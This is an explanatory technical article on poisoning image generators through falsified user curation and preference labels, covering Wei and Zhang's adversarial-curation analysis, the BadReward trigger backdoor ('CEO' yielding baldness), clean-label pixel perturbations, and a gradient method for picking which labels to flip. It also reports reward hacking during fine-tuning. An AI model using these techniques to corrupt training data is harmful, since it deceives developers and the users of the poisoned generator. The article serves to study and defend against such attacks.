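# Attacks on image generators through manipulated user feedback and curation

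## How people's choices shape image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney turn written descriptions into pictures. Developers first train them on very large sets of captioned images. Many developers then adjust them using records of people's choices, such as which of four pictures a user kept or which of two an annotator preferred. Anyone who can corrupt those records can influence what the generator draws. Most of the evidence on how much comes from two studies. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) examines generators that a company repeatedly retrains on the pictures its users pick. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents BadReward, an attack on the preference data that developers use to fine-tune a generator after its main training.

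### A generator as a distribution over pictures

An image generator given the prompt "a cat" a hundred times returns a hundred different pictures, so it is useful to describe the generator by its output distribution, meaning the probability that it produces each possible image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines generators as neural networks that learn a probability distribution from examples and draw new samples from it. The prompt narrows this distribution, but "a cat" still leaves open the breed, the pose, the lighting, and whether the result is a photograph or a cartoon.

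Feedback mostly affects the features of an image that the prompt doesn't specify. Suppose that 5 percent of a generator's cat pictures are in anime style, and that after a round of retraining 60 percent are. The old generator could have produced any of the new pictures, but the proportions have changed. Attackers who manipulate feedback try to change these proportions.

Most recent image generators use diffusion or a closely related method, flow matching. In diffusion training, a program mixes varying amounts of random noise into real images, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes part of the estimated noise at each of some tens of steps. The prompt steers each estimate, and the rough layout emerges before the fine detail. In flow matching, the network learns a velocity, the direction in which a partly noised image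 has to move to become a clean one. Different starting noise gives different pictures for the same prompt.

### Curation: one pick from a menu

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how users' choices enter training data. When a user types a prompt such as "butterfly going to the bathroom" into Midjourney, it returns four pictures, and the user can ask for a larger version of one. JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney images, includes only the enlarged pictures, so a developer who trains on it is training on Midjourney users' taste, intentionally or not. Selecting generated images for further training is called curation, and a developer who keeps retraining a generator on its own curated output runs a self-consuming loop. A model can also do some of the selecting, as when one fitted to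 human ratings selected images for the LAION-Aesthetics datasets.

Both Ferbach and colleagues and Wei and Zhang describe the pick with the Bradley–Terry rule, in a version that extends the original comparison of two options to a menu of $K$. Each image $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, a number for how much people like it, and

$$P(\text{user picks } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + e^{r(x_2)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

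Suppose a user chooses among four images with rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 13.83, shows that the user picks the best image 53 percent of the time, each of the middle two about 20 percent, and the worst 7 percent. Adding ten to all four rewards would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. Even an honest user picks the worst image about one time in fourteen, so a strange pick is weak evidence of bad faith.

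Ferbach and colleagues show that when the new model reproduces its training data exactly, an image's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the image's reward and always stays below $K$, the number of images on the menu. So with a menu of four, one round of retraining multiplies an image's probability by less than four. An image with probability zero stays at zero, whatever users choose. Developers can dilute the effect of users' choices by mixing real photographs or other reference images into each round. If all users choose honestly and developers add no such images, the average reward climbs towards its maximum over many rounds. Wei and Zhang measure sabotage against this baseline.

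### Preference pairs, reward models and fine-tuning

Other developers collect judgements deliberately. The basic record is a preference pair, which consists of two images, usually for one prompt, and a label for the one somebody preferred. Yuval Kirstain and colleagues built a widely used public collection, *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), by logging what people did in a web application for generating images. The first version had more than 500,000 examples, and the second has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026). A user's choice from a menu of images is easily converted into preference pairs. Wei and Zhang point out that a user who picks the second of three images has preferred it to the first and the third.

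These collections are small compared with the image sets that developers scrape from the web, and some are much smaller than Pick-a-Pic. Duan and colleagues used one with 44,900 comparisons. A modest number of people could produce 1 percent of it, or about 450 comparisons.

One use of the pairs is to train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward of any image for a given prompt. For two images the Bradley–Terry rule reduces to $\sigma(r(x_w) - r(x_l))$, where $x_w$ is the winner, $x_l$ the loser, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into a probability. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs,

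$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x_w) - r(x_l)\big)$$

Suppose the network scores image A one point above image B and so predicts a 73 percent chance that A wins. A label in favour of A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability the network had given to B winning. A label in favour of B narrows it in proportion to 0.73, so a false label for B changes the gap almost three times as much as a true label for A. This larger effect does not by itself reverse the ranking, because training settles where the predicted win rates match the rates in the data. If 73 percent of honest annotators prefer A and somebody reverses a random tenth of the labels, A's recorded win rate falls to about 68 percent and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to roughly 0.78.

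The reward model then steers the generator through reinforcement learning, in which a program generates images, scores them, and makes high-scoring results more likely. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to flow-matching generators. For each prompt, it generates a group of images and scores each one with the reward model. It then subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides by the spread. If the result is positive, the update raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to that image. Reinforcement learning needs variation to compare, but an ordinary flow-matching sampler adds no randomness after its starting noise, so Liu and colleagues modified the sampler to add fresh noise at every step while leaving the output distribution unchanged. With a reward model derived from human comparisons, their procedure raised the average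 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 21.72 to 23.31.

Reward-based fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. The training objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned output distribution has moved from the original one. Lai and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the new probability of an image is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, where $r(x)$ is the image's reward. If two images were equally likely before and their rewards differ by one point, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and 7.4 times as likely with $\beta = 0.5$. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, with very large menus and an ideal model, $t$ rounds of retraining on curated images give the same distribution as reward-based fine-tuning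 with $\beta = 1/t$. Under those conditions, ten rounds of people picking their favourites are equivalent to fine-tuning with a rather weak penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, although no one has to specify a reward.

The pairs can also train the generator directly, without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) does this, and Diffusion-DPO adapts it to image generators. If tuning with a reward $r$ multiplies probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, then the implicit reward for an image $x$ is $\beta \log(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))$, where $\pi$ is the tuned generator and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original, up to a constant that cancels when images are compared. DPO substitutes this expression for $r$ in the loss above, so the pairs train the generator itself.

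Calculating the probability of a finished picture takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO uses a substitute, which Lai and colleagues derive. The program adds the same noise to the preferred picture and the rejected one. The generator being trained and a frozen copy of the original each estimate that noise. The loss falls when the trained generator's estimate is more accurate than the copy's on the preferred picture, or less accurate on the rejected one. Over many pairs, the generator gets better at recovering pictures like the preferred ones and worse at recovering pictures like the rejected ones.

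Reinforcement learning and Diffusion-DPO give an attacker different opportunities. In reinforcement learning, a flawed reward model scores every image in every iteration, and Duan and colleagues argue that this repetition makes a small bias grow. However, it can only reinforce the content an attacker wants if the generator draws that content during tuning. Diffusion-DPO does not repeatedly generate and score images, but its preferred images can come from any source, and the generator need not have drawn anything like them during tuning.

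### What counts as manipulated feedback

Manipulated feedback is preference data whose labels or images someone has falsified in order to change what a generator produces. Both the falsification and the purpose are required, which matters in borderline cases.

The first difficulty, a serious one, is that some honest users have unusual taste. The Pick-a-Pic data include user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes an experiment that fits separate preferences for each of the 631 users with the most recorded pairs. By the definition, a person who sincerely likes what most people dislike is not manipulating anything. Wei and Zhang, however, model sabotage by assuming that a share $\phi$ of the selections comes from malicious users, who also follow the Bradley–Terry rule but with a different reward. If that share is 20 percent and the malicious reward is the ordinary one with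 its sign reversed, the worst picture's chance of selection in the menu of four above rises from 7 to about 16 percent, and the best picture's falls from 53 to 44 percent. A sincere minority of 20 percent with exactly opposite taste would produce the same figures, and click logs do not record the intentions that distinguish the two groups.

Careless clicking is not an attack because it isn't meant to change the generator. A bored annotator who clicks at random gives each of four pictures a 25 percent chance of being chosen, which makes the data worse. If a saboteur clicks at random to degrade the model, the clicks look identical, but they do count as an attack. Wei and Zhang put noisy and adversarial curation into one formula, which is reasonable for studying what happens to the generator, though it doesn't settle who is to blame.

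A rival's employee who signs up and votes sincerely is not manipulating the data, because the votes are true even though the motive may be hostile. Wei and Zhang's paper describes a hypothetical scenario in which a company collects honest preferences from its own customers, uses them to work out which choices would do the most harm, and then sends users to a competitor's service to make those choices falsely. Wei and Zhang report no real case of this. It is harder to classify a case in which a company recruits thousands of people who all sincerely share one taste. Each vote would be honest, but the total would mislead the developer about the wider public. The definition of manipulation excludes this case because it concerns single records and not who votes, though a developer might still reasonably want to guard against it.

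Attackers can manipulate feedback even when the annotators are honest. In a clean-label attack, honest annotators label the poisoned examples. In BadReward's clean-label version, the attacker submits two pictures for comparison. One is a good picture that fits the prompt, with changes to its pixels too slight for most people to notice. The other is visibly worse. The annotator correctly picks the good one. However, the reward model relies on an encoder, a network that converts images into lists of numbers, and the attacker's changes make the encoder represent the good picture much as it would represent one with quite different content. Training then attaches a high reward to that content. Checking the annotators' honesty would not reveal the attack. The definition of manipulated feedback has to cover images as well as labels because attacks like this one work through the images.

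Image generators can also get worse without an attack. A reward model only approximates people's taste, so a generator trained hard to score well can produce pictures that score well but are otherwise poor. This is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues saw it when they dropped the KL penalty. When they rewarded the generator for drawing the right objects in the right number, colour and position, accuracy reached 95 percent with or without the penalty, but an automatic rating of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. When they used a human-preference reward without the penalty, the quality ratings held up, but the outputs converged on a single style and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. Nobody had falsified any preferences, so a developer who sees quality or variety drop after fine-tuning cannot infer an attack from that alone.

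### Two aims

In general misalignment, the attacker wants the generator to get worse for the people who use it. Wei and Zhang study this aim in a setting where a company wants a competitor's product to drift away from what customers like and does not much care in which direction. The attack succeeds if the average of $e^{r(x)}$ over the generator's output, where $r$ is the reward of genuine users, falls from one round of retraining to the next when it would otherwise have risen. The attack does not target any particular prompt.

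Duan and colleagues study an attack with a narrower aim. The attacker chooses a trigger, an ordinary phrase likely to occur in users' prompts, and a target concept that the prompt does not mention. After the attack, prompts with the trigger should produce images with the concept, while all other prompts should work as before. Their pairs include "CEO" with baldness, "old" with eyeglasses, "fruit" with strawberries and "traffic accident" with blood. The natural measure of success is the concept appearance rate, the share of images for trigger prompts that contain the target concept.

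Several of those targets are unremarkable in any single picture. Many chief executives are bald, so a user who asks for one portrait and gets a bald man has no reason to complain. Only someone who generates many images for the right phrase and counts how often the feature appears could detect the attack. General misalignment is easier to detect because, if it works, ordinary users like the pictures less, and a developer who tracks satisfaction may notice.

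Neither aim is tied to one training method. Wei and Zhang contrast their attack with earlier work in which the attacker flips labels to promote or demote particular outcomes under a reward model. Nothing in the choice rule or the losses prevents an attacker from using curation to make a targeted change, or preference pairs to cause general damage.

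## When dishonest choices change what the model produces

An attacker who wants a generator to drift away from its users' taste has to work against a loop that normally drifts towards it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that drift, for honest users and no added real images, by comparing the images on a menu two at a time. Call $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$ the honest weight of image $x$, since an honest user picks images in proportion to it. With menus of $K$ images, one round of retraining changes the average honest weight by

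$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i<j}\frac{(w_i-w_j)^2}{w_1+\dots+w_K}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the menus that the generator might show. A square is never negative, so the average weight cannot fall, and it keeps rising as long as some menus contain images that people like to different degrees. From this expression Ferbach and colleagues derive a minimum gain per round of $\frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(w)/w_{\max}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is the variance of the weights across the generator's output and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight. The average can never exceed $w_{\max}$, so the gains must eventually shrink to nothing, and the variance shrinks with them.

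Repeated retraining on curated images eventually leaves only the best-liked of the generator's original images, in their original proportions to one another. If 3 percent of the original images have the highest reward, the generator ends up producing only those. It therefore loses variety even if nobody attacks it. In one of Ferbach and colleagues' tests, the data were points scattered around eight centres, with the highest reward near one of them. After repeated retraining on curated points, only the points around that centre remained.

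These results concern the average weight $e^{r}$, which can move differently from the average reward $r$. Suppose half of a generator's pictures have reward 0 and half have reward 2. Its average reward is 1 and its average weight is 4.2. Another generator whose pictures all have reward 1.2 has a higher average reward but a lower average weight, 3.3. A plot of average reward may therefore not follow the trend the theorems describe.

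Honest choices alone can quickly change what a generator produces. In a small example, a generator starts by producing two kinds of picture, A and B, equally often. A has honest weight 2 and B has honest weight 1, so an honest user who sees one of each picks A two times in three. When menus are very large, each round multiplies an image's probability by its weight divided by the average weight. The odds of A against B therefore double each round, and A's share rises from 50 percent to 67, 80, 89, 94 and 97 percent over five rounds.

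### Adding malicious users

In Wei and Zhang's model, the malicious share $\phi$ of the selections follows a reward $\tilde r$ and therefore weights $\tilde w = e^{\tilde r}$. The chance that image $x_k$ enters the training set from a menu of $K$ is

$$(1-\phi)\frac{w(x_k)}{w(x_1)+\dots+w(x_K)} + \phi\,\frac{\tilde w(x_k)}{\tilde w(x_1)+\dots+\tilde w(x_K)}$$

As menus grow, the sums in the denominators approach $K$ times the average weights, and the update from round $t$ to round $t+1$ becomes the rule in Wei and Zhang's Lemma 3.1:

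$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{w(x)}{\mathbb{E}[w]} + \phi\,\frac{\tilde w(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\tilde w]}\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the output distribution after $t$ rounds, and both averages are over $p_t$. Each group controls a fixed share of the next training set and spreads its picks over images in proportion to its own weights.

The rule assumes that each new model reproduces its training data exactly. Wei and Zhang acknowledge that limited training budgets and imperfect optimisation can break this assumption. The rule also assumes that the honest reward stays fixed, while the malicious share and the malicious reward may change from round to round. People's tastes might well shift as they see more generated pictures, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) covers that case.

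The update rule gives an exact formula for what happens to honest users. Multiply both sides by $w(x)$ and sum over all images. The honest part becomes $(1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]/\mathbb{E}[w]$ and the malicious part becomes $\phi\,\mathbb{E}[w\tilde w]/\mathbb{E}[\tilde w]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \mathrm{Var}(w) + \mathbb{E}[w]^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[w\tilde w] = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\tilde w) + \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde w]$, the average honest weight changes by

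$$(1-\phi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\tilde w)}{\mathbb{E}[\tilde w]}$$

The covariance is positive if malicious users tend to favour the same pictures as honest users, and negative if they tend to favour the others. With $\phi = 0$ the formula reduces to the honest gain, $\mathrm{Var}(w)/\mathbb{E}[w]$. This agrees with *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025), which proves that the gain is at least this large when users' tastes vary at random.

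The honest term can't be negative, so with very large menus the average honest weight falls only if the covariance is negative and the malicious term outweighs the honest one. How strongly a group discriminates between pictures can be measured by the ratio of its weights' standard deviation to their average. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two groups' weights, the average honest weight falls exactly when $-\rho$ times the malicious group's ratio exceeds $(1-\phi)/\phi$ times the honest group's ratio. With 20 percent malicious users, $(1-\phi)/\phi$ is 4, so even if their weights are perfectly negatively correlated with the honest ones, malicious users have to discriminate more than four times as strongly as honest users to lower the average.

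### Two kinds of picture under attack

Suppose malicious users have the opposite taste to honest users in the example, with weight 1 for A and 2 for B. When A and B each have a 50 percent share, the variance of the honest weights is 0.25, their covariance with the malicious weights is −0.25, and both averages are 1.5. With $\phi = 0.2$, the average honest weight rises by $(0.8 - 0.2) \times 0.25/1.5 = 0.1$, from 1.5 to 1.6. A's share rises from 50 percent to 60, then 68.6, and continues towards 100. The honest users' average improves in every round even though the covariance is always negative.

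The attack does delay A, which takes ten rounds to pass 95 percent instead of the five it takes when everyone is honest. Once B is rare, each round multiplies its share by $(1-\phi)/2 + 2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the fraction of malicious users. This factor is 0.5 with no malicious users and 0.8 with 20 percent. A real company retrains a limited number of times, so a delay of five rounds might do as much commercial damage as a permanent change.

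B survives permanently if that multiplier exceeds 1, which happens when $\phi$ is above one third. Setting A's share equal to its next value gives the share at which the loop settles, $2 - 3\phi$. This is 80 percent at $\phi = 0.4$, 50 percent at $\phi = 0.5$, and zero once $\phi$ reaches two thirds.

Two opposed groups can reach a compromise even when one is larger, because malicious users contribute the same share of the training set however rare B becomes. When almost every picture is an A, the few B pictures get about twice their proportionate share of the malicious picks, which can offset the honest users' preference for A. This advantage shrinks as B spreads. Zhao and colleagues instead model disagreement as a separate random disturbance to how much a user likes each image, and with very large menus these disturbances average out into a single weight per image. If each picture in the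 example independently received the malicious weight with probability $\phi$, A's averaged weight would be $2-\phi$ and B's would be $1+\phi$, so A would take over completely below $\phi = 0.5$ and B completely above it. An organised group with a consistent taste can therefore preserve an unpopular style at a share where the same amount of scattered disagreement could not.

Whether honest users see a decline depends on when the attack starts. If 40 percent of users are malicious ($\phi = 0.4$) and the generator starts from an even split, A's share rises from 50 to 80 percent, and honest users get a generator that improves less than it could have. If the company has already retrained on honest choices until A makes up 95 percent, the same proportion of malicious users lowers A's share to 80 percent, and honest users see the generator get worse. An attack can do more damage to a generator that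 already matches its users' taste, and a competitor would also have more reason to attack it.

The strength of the malicious preference also matters a great deal. If malicious weights are 1 for A and 10 for B, B survives once malicious users make more than 5.3 percent of the selections. Honest people disagree and sometimes click carelessly, which keeps their weights fairly close together. Recruits who follow instructions can be much more consistent, so their weights can be further apart. The 5.3 percent figure depends on very large menus, but most interfaces show a handful of images.

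### What the published bounds establish

Wei and Zhang don't state the exact formula. Their Lemma 3.3 gives a floor and a ceiling for the new average honest weight, for a menu of any size. The floor is

$$\mathbb{E}[w] + \frac{K-1}{K}\left[(1-\phi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{w_{\max}} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\tilde w)}{\tilde w_{\min}}\right]$$

and the ceiling is the same expression with $w_{\min}$ in place of $w_{\max}$ and $\tilde w_{\max}$ in place of $\tilde w_{\min}$. They conclude that a loop with positive covariance is robust and still converges to the maximum reward, whereas with negative covariance convergence "is no longer guaranteed" and the reward may oscillate.

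The statement about negative covariance is correct, but a floor below the starting average means only that the proof no longer rules out a fall. In the two-class example with $\phi = 0.4$, very large menus and an even split, the floor is 1.475 and the ceiling is 1.6. The starting average of 1.5 lies between them, so the lemma doesn't determine whether honest users gain or lose. The exact formula gives 1.533, a gain.

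Wei and Zhang's printed floor is too high whenever the covariance is positive. In the appendix, they correctly divide a positive covariance by the largest malicious weight and a negative one by the smallest, but they then print the smallest weight for both cases. For example, suppose the malicious users have the same taste as everyone else, so that everybody is effectively honest. If both groups have weights 2 and 1, the starting split is even, and $\phi = 0.5$, the average weight rises from 1.5 to 1.667. The printed floor is 1.6875, which is higher than the true value. Dividing by the largest weight instead gives a valid floor of 1.625. The ceiling has the mirror-image mistake. Neither mistake changes the conclusion that, with very large menus, a positive covariance makes the average honest weight rise.

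The further claim that the reward then converges to its maximum isn't true in general. Suppose a generator produces three kinds of picture with honest weights 21, 20 and 19, and malicious weights 1, 100 and 50. They start at 10, 50 and 40 percent of the output, and 20 percent of users are malicious. The covariance stays positive throughout, so the average honest weight rises every round. But malicious users almost never pick the first kind, which honest users prefer, and its share shrinks by at least 14 percent a round until it disappears. The average climbs from 19.7 to 20, short of the maximum of 21. An attacker could use this to remove a well-liked style while a company's measure of average satisfaction kept improving.

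### Smaller menus

Smaller menus, such as Midjourney's menu of four, slow down both the loop and an attacker. With only honest users, one round raises A from 50 percent to 58 percent with menus of two, 63 percent with menus of four, and 67 percent with very large ones.

Menus of two are the easiest to analyse, because the loop increases the share of whichever kind is chosen in more than half of the mixed pairs. Honest users choose A in two thirds of these pairs. If malicious users make a fraction $\phi$ of the choices and always pick B when the menu includes it, A is chosen in $(1-\phi) \times 2/3$ of the mixed pairs, which is more than half only if $\phi$ is below 25 percent. Above that level, B takes over the whole output.

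With menus of four, a rare picture has four chances to appear on each menu. If one B appears with three As, an honest user picks it one time in seven and a malicious user picks it every time. While B is rare, each round therefore multiplies B's share by $4\,[(1-\phi)/7 + \phi]$, which exceeds 1 when $\phi$ is above 12.5 percent. For a menu of $K$ images, the threshold in this example is $1/(2K)$. The table compares malicious users who always pick B with milder ones who have weights 1 and 2.

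| Images on the menu | Malicious weights 1 and 2: B survives above | A vanishes above | Malicious users always pick B: B survives above | A vanishes above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 58.3% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Very large | 33.3% | 66.7% | any share | 50% |

Larger menus make it easier for a minority to keep B from disappearing but harder for it to eliminate A. If 20 percent of users always pick B, A takes over completely with menus of two but settles at about 60 percent with menus of four. At 30 percent, B takes over completely with menus of two, but A and B coexist with menus of four. So showing fewer images doesn't make a company safer in every respect.

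Small menus also weaken the covariance condition. For a particular menu, the malicious term in the change of the average honest weight is a sum over pairs of

$$\frac{(w_i-w_j)(\tilde w_i-\tilde w_j)}{\tilde w_1+\dots+\tilde w_K}$$

and some pairs can contribute negative amounts even when the overall covariance is positive. Take three equally likely pictures with honest weights 15, 10 and 13, and malicious weights 1, 100 and 10,000. The malicious users nearly always prefer the third picture, which honest users like slightly more than the average of 12.67, and this makes the covariance positive. When menus are very large, the third picture is always available and the average rises. With menus of two it is often missing, and when a menu contains only the first two pictures, malicious users nearly always pick the one with honest weight 10 over the one with 15. If 30 percent of users are malicious,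 the average honest weight falls from 12.67 to 12.65.

The drop in reward is tiny and the example is somewhat contrived, but it contradicts the general claim that positive covariance makes the reward rise. Wei and Zhang's proof wrongly treats every pair as if it had the same sign as the overall covariance. On the menus that people actually see, the covariance is a good but not conclusive guide to whether an attack is working.

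### Mixing in real images

When a company mixes real images into the curated ones, Wei and Zhang write the real fraction of each training set as $1/(1+\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 1$ means half. Suppose the real images contain equal numbers of A and B, and menus are very large. The share of A then settles at these levels:

| Malicious share, with weights 1 and 2 | Curated images only | Half real images |
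|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 59% |
| 40% | 80% | 53% |
| 60% | 20% | 47% |

Real images pull the output back towards the real distribution, whether the users choosing are honest or malicious. With 60 percent malicious users, A stays at 47 percent instead of dropping to 20, but honest users never get more than 64 percent A. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real images does not defend against malicious curation, and their experiments with real photographs are consistent with this. They are right if a defence has to restore what honest users would have chosen, but the mixture helps considerably if a company only wants to limit the damage.

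Their theoretical argument is Lemma 3.4, which covers a loop that starts from the real distribution and has a constant malicious share. According to the lemma, the average honest weight after $t+1$ rounds is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[w] + \phi\,(1+\lambda)\left(1-\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^{t}\right)\mathrm{Cov}_{\min}$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_{\min}$ is the lowest covariance in any round so far. If it is positive, the average stays above the real-data level. If it is negative, the floor sinks below that level.

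The proof contains two errors. One is the factor $1+\lambda$, which comes from summing the series $q + q^2 + \dots + q^t$ with $q = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The correct sum is $\lambda(1-q^t)$, so the factor should be $\lambda$, which is 1 rather than 2 when half the images are real. When the covariance is negative, this error only makes the floor lower than necessary. When it is positive, the printed floor overstates what honest users are guaranteed.

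The other error is more serious and makes Lemma 3.4 false as printed. Wei and Zhang omit the division by $\mathbb{E}[\tilde w]$ in a preliminary lemma, and the omission carries over into Lemma 3.4. Subtracting ten from every malicious reward does not change which pictures malicious users pick, but it makes the covariance about 22,000 times smaller, which raises the printed lower bound almost to the real-data average. In the two-class example with $\phi = 0.6$ and half real images, the bound would then be practically 1.5, but the average honest weight settles at 1.47.

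For very large menus, replacing $1+\lambda$ with $\lambda$ and the covariance with $\mathrm{Cov}(w,\tilde w)/\mathbb{E}[\tilde w]$ corrects both errors. The corrected floor still leaves out the honest users' own contribution, so it can fall below the real-data average even when nobody is harmed. At $\phi = 0.4$ with half real images, the corrected floor is about 1.43, but the average honest weight ends at 1.53, above the real-data average of 1.5. Once the loop has settled, the average honest weight equals the real-data average plus $\lambda$ times the exact one-round change for curated images, evaluated at the settled distribution. Honest users end up worse off than with the real distribution exactly when that change is negative.

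Zhao and colleagues examine what happens when everyone's reward shifts slightly, which is related to how much real data a company needs to keep an attack within fixed limits. Without real images, an arbitrarily small shift can send the loop to a completely different end point. If A has weight 2.00 and B has weight 1.99, raising B's reward by 0.01 is enough to change the final output from all A to all B. The change would be slow, because B's odds would improve by only half a percent per round, and B would need nearly 600 rounds to go from half the output to 95 percent. The result describes the limit of endless retraining, so it is little help in predicting what happens when a company retrains a few dozen times.

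The instability goes away when the training data includes enough real images. Zhao and colleagues prove this for menus of $K$ images when the share of real images is above $(K-1)/K$, or 75 percent for menus of four. If real images make up 90 percent of each training set and no reward changes by more than one point, the probability of any set of images moves by at most 17 percentage points, however long the company keeps retraining. Their theorem covers a shift in everybody's taste, so it doesn't directly apply to a separate malicious group.

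One result from Ferbach and colleagues still holds when users choose dishonestly. Above the same threshold, no image's probability can exceed $1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$ times its probability in the real data. They state this for honest users, but the proof relies only on the fact that one round of curation multiplies an image's probability by at most $K$, which is true whatever users choose and why. With 90 percent real images and menus of four, the limit is 1.5 times, so an attacker could raise a feature that appears in 2 percent of real pictures to 3 percent at most. The same limit applies to honest users who want more of that feature. It therefore also restricts how much a company can give users more of what they like, which is usually why it retrains on their choices.

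## Choosing which preferences to falsify

To reliably steer a generator away from its users' taste, an attacker needs some idea of what that taste is. In Wei and Zhang's scenario, the attacker is a rival platform that learns this from its own customers. The rival obtains pictures from the target's generator, shows them to its customers and records their choices as preference pairs. It trains a reward model on these honest pairs, works out which labels would do the most harm if reversed, and uses the altered data to guide malicious users on the target platform. These users act through the ordinary selection buttons, so the rival needs no access to the target's servers. Once the target retrains on the picks, its output distribution shifts and the rival's calculation is out of date, so the rival repeats the process with fresh pictures and updates its reward model for the next round.

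Each of the rival's $n$ pairs has two images, $x_i$ and $z_i$, and a label $o_i$ that is 0 if the customer preferred $x_i$, 1 if they preferred $z_i$, and 0.5 for a tie. The attack adds $\delta_i$, which is −1, 0 or 1, to each label. The flip budget $\kappa$ limits changed labels to $\kappa n$, so with 1,000 pairs and $\kappa = 0.2$ the rival may reverse up to 200.

### The objective

Call the honest reward model $R$, and call the model that results from training on the altered pairs $\tilde R$. Wei and Zhang look for the changes $\delta$ that minimise

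$$\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{R(x)},\, e^{\tilde R(x)}\right] + \alpha\,\mathrm{dist}(R,\tilde R)$$

The covariance determines whether malicious choices can lower honest users' average weight, where $R$ and $\tilde R$ represent the honest and malicious rewards. The second term measures how far $\tilde R$ is from $R$, for instance as the average absolute difference between their scores, and $\alpha$ sets how much this distance counts. Wei and Zhang include this term so that the malicious choices don't look anomalous. The two terms conflict because moving $\tilde R$ away from $R$ lowers the covariance but raises the distance.

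The covariance is an imperfect measure of harm because the objective leaves out the division by the average of $e^{\tilde R}$ that appears in the exact formula for very large menus. Suppose half the pictures have an honest reward of 1 and half have −1, and $\tilde R$ gives them $-c$ and $c$ instead. As $c$ rises from 1 to 3 to 5, the average distance rises from 2 to 4 to 6 and the covariance falls from −1.4 to −11.8 to −87.2, but the covariance after the division falls only from −0.90 to −1.17 to −1.18. An attacker who minimised the objective with a modest $\alpha$ would therefore choose a far more conspicuous $\tilde R$ for almost no extra harm. The flip budget is the main thing preventing this, since honest labels make up the rest of the data that $\tilde R$ learns from.

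### Searching with gradients

The labels affect the objective only through $\tilde R$, which comes from training a network on the altered pairs. The problem therefore has two levels, an outer choice of labels and an inner training run. The outer choice is also discrete. With 100 pairs and 20 flips, there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible sets of flips, and evaluating each one requires a separate training run.

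Wei and Zhang's gradient method first relaxes the choice. It lets each $\delta_i$ take any value between −1 and 1, so that a pair can count as, say, 30 percent reversed, and then calculates which small changes would lower the objective fastest. The difficult part is the effect of a label on the trained network's parameters $\tilde\theta$, because no formula gives $\tilde\theta$ directly. The implicit function theorem gets around this. When training has finished, the gradient of the loss $L$ is zero. A small change to a label makes the gradient nonzero, and the parameters have to move until it is zero again. How far they move depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how the gradient responds to the parameters:

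$$\frac{d\tilde\theta}{d\delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{d\nabla L}{d\delta}$$

Suppose, for example, that a reward model's only parameter is the reward gap between pictures A and B, and that A has beaten B in 73 of 100 comparisons. Training sets the gap to $\ln(73/27) = 0.99$. The Hessian is $100 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 = 19.7$, and reversing one of A's wins shifts the gradient by 1, so each reversal should shrink the gap by $1/19.7$, or 0.051. Ten reversals should therefore reduce it to 0.49, whereas retraining with 63 wins gives 0.53. The estimate becomes less accurate as reversals accumulate, so the algorithm takes limited steps and trains a new reward model before each one.

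In a larger network, the shift that a pair causes is the gradient of $\tilde R(x_i)$ minus the gradient of $\tilde R(z_i)$, both with respect to the parameters. Two images that the network processes almost identically therefore cause only a small shift, which makes the pair of little use to the attacker.

After the last step, the algorithm converts the fractional solution to whole labels by fully reversing the $\kappa n$ labels with the largest changes. This can lose much of the solution's effect, because small changes spread over many pairs become full reversals of a few. The printed algorithm also has a flaw in that it allows $o_i + \delta_i$ to range from −1 to 1, although a label should lie between 0 and 1. A pair with label 0 can then receive a large negative $\delta_i$, which strengthens the honest preference, but the selection by size would still reverse that label. *Preference Poisoning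 Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method earlier and avoided this problem by keeping the sum between 0 and 1.

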